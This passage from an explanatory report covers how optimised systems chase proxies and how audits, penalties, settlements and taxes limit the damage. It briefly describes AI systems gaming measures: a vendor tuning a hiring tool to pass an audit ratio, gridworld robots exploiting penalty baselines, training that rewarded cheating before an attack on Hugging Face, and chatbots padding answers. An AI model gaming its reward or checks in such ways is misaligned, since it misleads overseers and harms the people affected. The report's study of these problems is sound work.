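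Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. If 20 more applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio is 45/120 ÷ 0.5, or 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues did this worst-case calculation wherever audits gave enough information and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

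Some of the audits had little to do with real hiring. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and one audit used scores from a random-number generator. Another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

Much of this was legal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

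The city has a similar problem with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) covers another state audit, which found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are disclosing more of the tools they use, or just that they have more tools.

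The law has probably made public some information that employers would have kept private, but it can't show whether hiring has become fairer. *Null Compliance* reaches the same conclusion, because nobody knows how many tools are in use or how the unaudited ones behave.

### What the rules leave out

None of these rules or methods requires anyone to report on a system's objective, its unequal effects and its use of resources together.

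| Rule or method | What the system optimises | Unequal effects | Energy or water | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-variable audit (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | No | The organisation |
| Reward Report (voluntary) | Yes | If the developers include them | If the developers include them | Whoever the developers choose |
| EU Digital Services Act | Main parameters of recommenders | As a risk to assess | No | The public, with redactions, and vetted researchers |
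| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | No | Energy | Regulators, on request |
| EU data-centre reporting | No | No | Both | Regulators, and the public as totals |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | By sex and race | No | The public |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No | The state and the public, with redactions |

The EU AI Act comes closest to revealing the divergence for resource use, because it requires the same document to cover a model's objective and its energy use. The Digital Services Act comes closest for inequality, but companies choose how to measure the risks they assess. New York's law requires a measure of unequal results but doesn't require the employer to say what the tool predicts, so a reader can't tell whether a wrong target caused those results.

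New York's audits also omit income. They compare people by sex and race, so the job service could pass one while disadvantaging people who have little money for mobile data.

Combining the existing reports wouldn't fill these gaps, because data centre reports don't list which models are run and model documentation doesn't show which users did badly. Suppose the job service switched its target from clicks to hires. To learn whether this narrowed the gap between users and saved energy, a regulator would need the same company to report hires for each group and energy per hire, both before and after the change.

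### When an audit score becomes a target

One objection is that companies will optimise the number an audit produces, as they would any other. For example, New York lets employers leave out periods of past data when calculating a tool's impact ratio, as long as they disclose this. If the ratio in four equally busy quarters was 0.74, 0.77, 0.79 and 0.82, the average is 0.78, but an employer could audit the last quarter alone and report 0.82. Gerchick and colleagues warn more generally of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or model that gives the most flattering result.

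An employer can also improve the ratio without helping anyone. If the tool passes more women to the next stage and a manager then rejects them, the tool's ratio rises while the number of women hired stays the same. Like any other proxy, an audit can leave people out. New York's rules let auditors omit groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, these omissions removed a fifth of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

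The objection is a good reason to distrust a single published ratio, especially one with a well-known threshold. It is weaker against audits that give companies less choice. A regulator could specify the period and require the company's own data. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public register and keep old audits online, because some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. Comparing several outcomes also helps, because it is harder to improve the figures for interviews, hires and job retention together without treating applicants better.

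Audits also give a system less chance to exploit a measure than training does. A reward model can score millions of answers while a system learns to exploit it, but an audit typically happens once a year. That advantage disappears if a software vendor trains its tool to reach a ratio of 0.8. The tool could then reach that ratio on the vendor's data and do worse elsewhere, so an auditor would have to test it on applicants and outcomes that the vendor hadn't used in training.

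## Governance: limiting the damage

Once an audit finds that a proxy does harm, somebody still has to change the system or give its owner a reason to. The best remedy depends on the cause. Better measurement can help when the objective doesn't serve the owner's own goals, but when the owner's interests conflict with other people's, a rule or penalty is needed to make the harm less profitable. If the system uses up something nobody charges for, such as clean air, a government can charge for it or limit its use.

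### Penalties for side effects

Designers can't list every side effect in advance, but they can penalise a system for changing the world more than its task requires. Researchers have tested two such penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where a program moves from square to square. Both penalties measure a change by what the system can still do afterwards.

The first is relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). A robot might have to cross a room with a box in its way. It can push the box into a corner, where the box will stay stuck, and finish with 45 points, or it can take a longer route, push the box aside and finish with 43.

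Suppose the box could stand on any of ten squares. Once the box is in the corner, the robot can't move it to the other nine, so it has lost 0.9 of the possibilities. If it pushes the box aside, it can push it back later and has lost nothing. With a penalty of 5 times the share lost, the corner route scores 40.5 and the robot takes the longer one. With a penalty of only 1 times the share, the corner route scores 44.1 and the robot still takes it. (Another version of the measure also gives less credit for possibilities that take longer to reach.)

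Attainable utility preservation, the second method, comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It tracks how well the system could pursue other goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the reward the system could earn on the i-th other goal if it took action a in situation s and pursued that goal from then on. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty is

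λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where a₀ is a baseline action, usually doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the system is. Gains in ability count as well as losses, so a robot that collects the keys to every room also loses points.

The other goals don't have to resemble what people want. In the gridworld experiments that Turner describes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even randomly generated goals made the program cautious without making it useless, likely because a box stuck in a corner gets in the way of many different goals. The method also compared favourably with a reachability penalty.

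Any such penalty needs a baseline against which to measure change. If the baseline is the starting state, a robot working near a conveyor belt that carries a meal to a diner is penalized when she eats, so it has an incentive to stop her. Another baseline is what would have happened if the robot had never acted. But if the robot's task is to save a vase that is about to fall off the belt, it can reduce its penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it. A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so once the vase is safe, the robot gains nothing by breaking it.

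The main objection to penalizing side effects is that doing nothing may be harmful, or even impossible. A feed has to show posts in some order. If the penalty is measured against the present order, it helps preserve whatever inequality that order contains, and showing a job advert to more women would count as a side effect. A penalty on action would also do little for the driver stuck on the ramp, since keeping a car parked is close to doing nothing.

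*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a way to adjust λ while the system is in use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This helps if the designers don't know how cautious to make the system. But as with early stopping and replacing the proxy along the way, somebody has to recognise an undesirable outcome when it happens. A better λ also doesn't correct an unfair baseline.

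### Floors, ceilings and weights

Designers who already know which group or resource needs protection can protect it more directly, by adding it to the objective with a weight or by setting a limit that every decision must respect, whatever its score. Nokhiz and colleagues do both, with weights for harm to outsiders and a hard limit on resources.

A weighted objective and a floor can look equivalent until circumstances change. In the four-group feed, the proxy was A + B, and C and D ended with nothing. If the designers optimise A + B + 0.3 × (C + D) instead, C and D end at about 2.03 each, almost the same as with a floor of 2. Suppose advertisers then start to pay three times as much to reach A and B, and the company triples the weight on those groups. C and D each drop to 0.70 under the weighted objective but stay at 2 with the floor.

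A floor is harder to meet when resources run short. If the feed's resource limit fell from 100 to 10, keeping C and D at 2 would use 8 and leave A and B with only 1 each. A floor of 2 for all four groups would need 16, so no feed could meet it. The weighted objective would still produce a feasible feed, with about 2.1 each for A and B, but C and D would get only about 0.6 each.

An energy ceiling set in tokens can apply to a whole batch of answers or to each answer, and the choice affects which questions get a full answer. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 easy questions that need 500 tokens each and 10 hard ones that need 5,000 each. A ceiling of 100,000 tokens for the batch leaves room for every answer, since together they need 95,000. A ceiling of 1,000 tokens per answer has the same maximum total but would cut off all the hard answers.

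A ceiling on total energy use also prevents a rebound, which a penalty on each answer doesn't. But when the company reaches the ceiling, it has to choose whose questions to turn away, most likely those of people who don't pay. An energy ceiling may therefore need to come with a guaranteed minimum level of access.

One objection to a floor is that it requires a measure of each group's welfare, and designers often use proxies because they lack one. A rough measure may be enough to tell whether a group is in serious trouble. But an optimiser tends to push the measured figure down to the floor, so designers who trust the measure less should set the floor higher, although this leaves everyone else somewhat worse off.

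### How Meta changed its housing adverts

Meta changed the optimiser that delivers its housing adverts under legal pressure, and the case is unusually well documented. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its delivery system discriminated by race and sex, among other things. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which the court approved the same month, Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build what it called a Variance Reduction System. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum.

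The system compares the people who see an advert with the people who could have seen it. The second group, the eligible audience, consists of users who match the advertiser's choices and have seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who see more adverts count for more. For each advert,

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of eligible views − group's share of the advert's views|.

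If women make up 50 per cent of eligible views but 40 per cent of an advert's views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 per cent. Meta's software then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two shares closer together. It takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes.

The settlement set targets for the share of housing adverts with a variance below a given limit. The table gives the targets and results for adverts with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

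| Characteristic | Limit on variance | Target share of adverts | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid with the department's consent, calculated exactly the same figures as Meta, but from totals that Meta supplied.

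In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts and labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. Variance by sex was below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 cases even without the system, so there was less to correct.

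They had to estimate the eligible shares by averaging over the adverts that went through the system, which builds in some agreement. Still, adverts for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women would be unlikely to reach such similar audiences by chance.

With the system on, the adverts also reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. In four of six tests with the hair-product advert, both of the groups compared saw it less, which is known as "levelling down". If 600 men and 400 women would have seen an advert, a company can achieve perfect balance by showing it to 400 of each, which helps no women. The settlement's targets permitted this because they covered only the groups' relative shares and set no minimum for the number of people reached.

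The targets had two other weaknesses. They counted views rather than people, so an advert that 100 men saw once and one woman saw 100 times would have had no variance by sex. They also counted every advert equally, whatever the size of its audience. Imana and colleagues estimated from political adverts that if a platform exempted the largest 19 per cent of adverts, as the race target allowed, about 79 per cent of views would escape correction. They don't claim that Meta did this.

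Some extra cost is hard to avoid when one group is more expensive to reach. In the earlier $300 example, showing the job advert equally to men and women raises the average price of a view from 1 cent to 1.25 cents. But Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advert's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends that future settlements count the people reached, rule out levelling down and give outside auditors the data they need.

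Legal pressure seems to have mattered. Austin (2023) reports in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts in October 2023. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advert as housing, Black users accounted for about 43 to 44 per cent of its views. When they labelled it as a job or credit advert, the share was 55 to 60 per cent, not far below the 60 to 65 per cent without the system. This was a small test of one advert, but it suggests that Meta's voluntary version was weaker.

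The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Neither side appears to have announced an extension or published what Meta has done since. That may now be harder for outsiders to find out. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, reports in its *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) that federal agencies refused to give it their data on housing discrimination complaints, the first such refusal since its reports began in 1996.

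### Rules for engagement-based feeds

Another Meta settlement, from August 2026, directly restricts the company's feeds. American states had sued Meta, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to maximise profits while holding children's attention for longer and longer, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). Meta denied the allegations. If they are true, the engagement proxy served Meta well, and the problem was a conflict of interest between the company and the children using its platforms.

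Under the settlement described in Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms*, teenagers can choose a chronological feed of posts from people they are connected with. By default, they can't use the apps for more than two hours a day or between midnight and 6 a.m., and Meta hides the number of likes. An auditor chosen jointly by Meta and the states will check compliance. Meta is expected to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, or about $17 billion if conditions that include similar commitments from other platforms are met.

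The two-hour limit works like a resource ceiling on attention. It stops Meta's software from raising engagement by extending use past two hours, but the software can still fill those hours with whatever holds attention best. The chronological feed changes the objective itself, but only for teenagers who choose it. Many may not choose it, since the adult Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues studied slightly preferred the posts the algorithm selected overall.

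A platform that restrains itself can also lose users to rivals that don't. The settlement partly allows for this by lowering Meta's default limit from two hours to one if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Rossini (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, is more sceptical and sees an attempt to constrain TikTok and YouTube. The comparison with a tax is generous in one respect, because a tax on harm falls when the harm falls, while these payments depend partly on what Meta's rivals do.

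It is too early to judge the results because Meta had six months from late August to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

### Enforcement in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than the American settlement in one way, by requiring the largest platforms to offer users of every age a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling them. These platforms must also reduce the systemic risks they identify, if necessary by changing how the recommender works. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

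The Commission fined X €120 million over researchers' access to data, misleading verification badges and a poor public archive of adverts. None of these concerned what X's feed optimises, so the case is evidence that the Commission will enforce disclosure duties, but not that it can make a platform change its objective.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply only from August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For energy, though, the developer only has to document consumption, so an extremely wasteful model can comply.

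Fines deter a company only if their expected cost exceeds what it gains from the harmful product. If a harmful feed earns an extra $1 billion a year and the chance of a fine in any year is 10 per cent, the fine must exceed $10 billion for the company to lose money on average. A regulator can avoid having to set such a large fine by ordering the company to change the product, but it has to know which change to order.

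### Who pays for electricity and pollution

A regulator can tax external costs without understanding the AI system. Suppose a company can buy electricity for its data centre from a gas plant for 5 cents per kilowatt-hour or from a wind farm with batteries for 7 cents. The gas plant's pollution does 3 cents of damage to other people. Without a tax, the company chooses gas. A tax of 3 cents raises the price of gas power to 8 cents, so the company switches to wind. The switch costs the company 2 cents per kilowatt-hour and prevents 3 cents of damage.

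If wind cost 9 cents, the company would keep using gas and pay the tax. On 100 million kilowatt-hours, that would raise $3 million, but the plant's neighbours would still breathe the pollution and would gain only if the government spent the money on them. Nokhiz and colleagues warn that such economic remedies can put efficiency ahead of equity. Companies may also pass the tax on to customers, and if it applies to all electricity, poorer households will probably lose a larger share of their income. Returning the revenue in equal payments would offset much of this.

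A pollution tax would probably affect where AI's electricity comes from more than how much text chatbots write. Electricity was a small part of the cost of the hardware that Yang and Armour compared. A tax that raised the price of electricity by 60 per cent would add between $300 and about $1,000 a year, which seems too little to make many buyers choose a different model.

Governments can also cap total pollution and let companies trade permits, a system known as cap-and-trade. Growth in AI then can't raise total emissions from the sources the cap covers. But trading doesn't control where the pollution happens, so a company can buy permits and run its gas plant beside a poor neighbourhood.

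A special electricity tariff for large users can make data centres, instead of households, pay for the new lines and power stations they require. It can also cover the risk that a company requests a huge connection and then doesn't use it. Ohio's regulator approved such a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. It requires large new data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years. A company can avoid such charges by generating its own power. This protects other people's bills but may increase local air pollution, so a tariff works best alongside a pollution tax.

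Efficiency standards make operators pay for better equipment, though lower energy bills may offset some of the expense. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set a maximum power usage effectiveness of 1.2 for data centres that open from July 2026. A limit on this ratio doesn't account for total consumption or what the computers are doing. A standard for energy per completed task could reduce more of the waste, if regulators could agree on what counts as a task and what counts as a good enough answer.

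The bluntest measure is to delay or refuse new grid connections. This protects existing customers from shortages but hurts developers, who have to wait, and towns that wanted the investment. It can also give developers more reason to build their own gas plants. A regulator can reduce that incentive by connecting a data centre sooner if it agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power.

### Limits on training

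Rules can also apply before a system exists. For example, a government could require a safety case before a developer starts a large reinforcement-learning run. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. The nuclear industry and other hazardous industries already prepare them. The developer would have to justify going ahead, so a regulator wouldn't have to find a fault first.

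The attack on Hugging Face suggests how this might help, since OpenAI's earlier training had rewarded cheating. A reviewer who demanded evidence that every task was solvable and that cheating earned nothing might have found the problem before the run. However, the developer writes the case and knows far more than the reviewer. Giving reviewers access to the training tasks would help, because they could themselves look for ways to cheat.

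Safety cases would do little about inequality or resource use unless the rules required them to cover both. If safety cases covered only catastrophic risks, as the Illinois audits do, a reward model could pass even if it gave lower scores to African American Language or rewarded padding. A limit on the size of training runs would save some electricity directly. But while chips are scarce, a developer that can't use its processors for training will probably use them to serve customers, so total consumption may hardly fall.

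### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Measure | Cause it mainly treats | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Side-effect penalty | Wrong objective | The operator, through slower or more cautious work |
| Group floor | Wrong objective, or a conflict of interest if the law requires it | Groups above the floor |
| Energy ceiling | Unpriced resource | Users whose requests the operator turns away |
| Meta's housing-advert system | Conflict of interest | Advertisers, and users who no longer see the advert |
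| Limits on feeds | Conflict of interest | The platform |
| Pollution tax or permits | Unpriced resource | The polluter, then its customers |
| Large-user tariff | Unpriced resource (grid capacity) | The data centre |
| Efficiency standard | Unpriced resource | The data centre |
| Connection limit | Unpriced resource (grid capacity) | Developers waiting to connect |
| Safety case before training | Wrong objective | The developer |

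One system can have all three problems. A chatbot that pads its answers has a wrong objective, and the pollution from its electricity is an unpriced cost. If the company charges by the token, it also has a conflict of interest, because it earns more from padded answers and may not correct the reward until customers complain or a rule requires it to.
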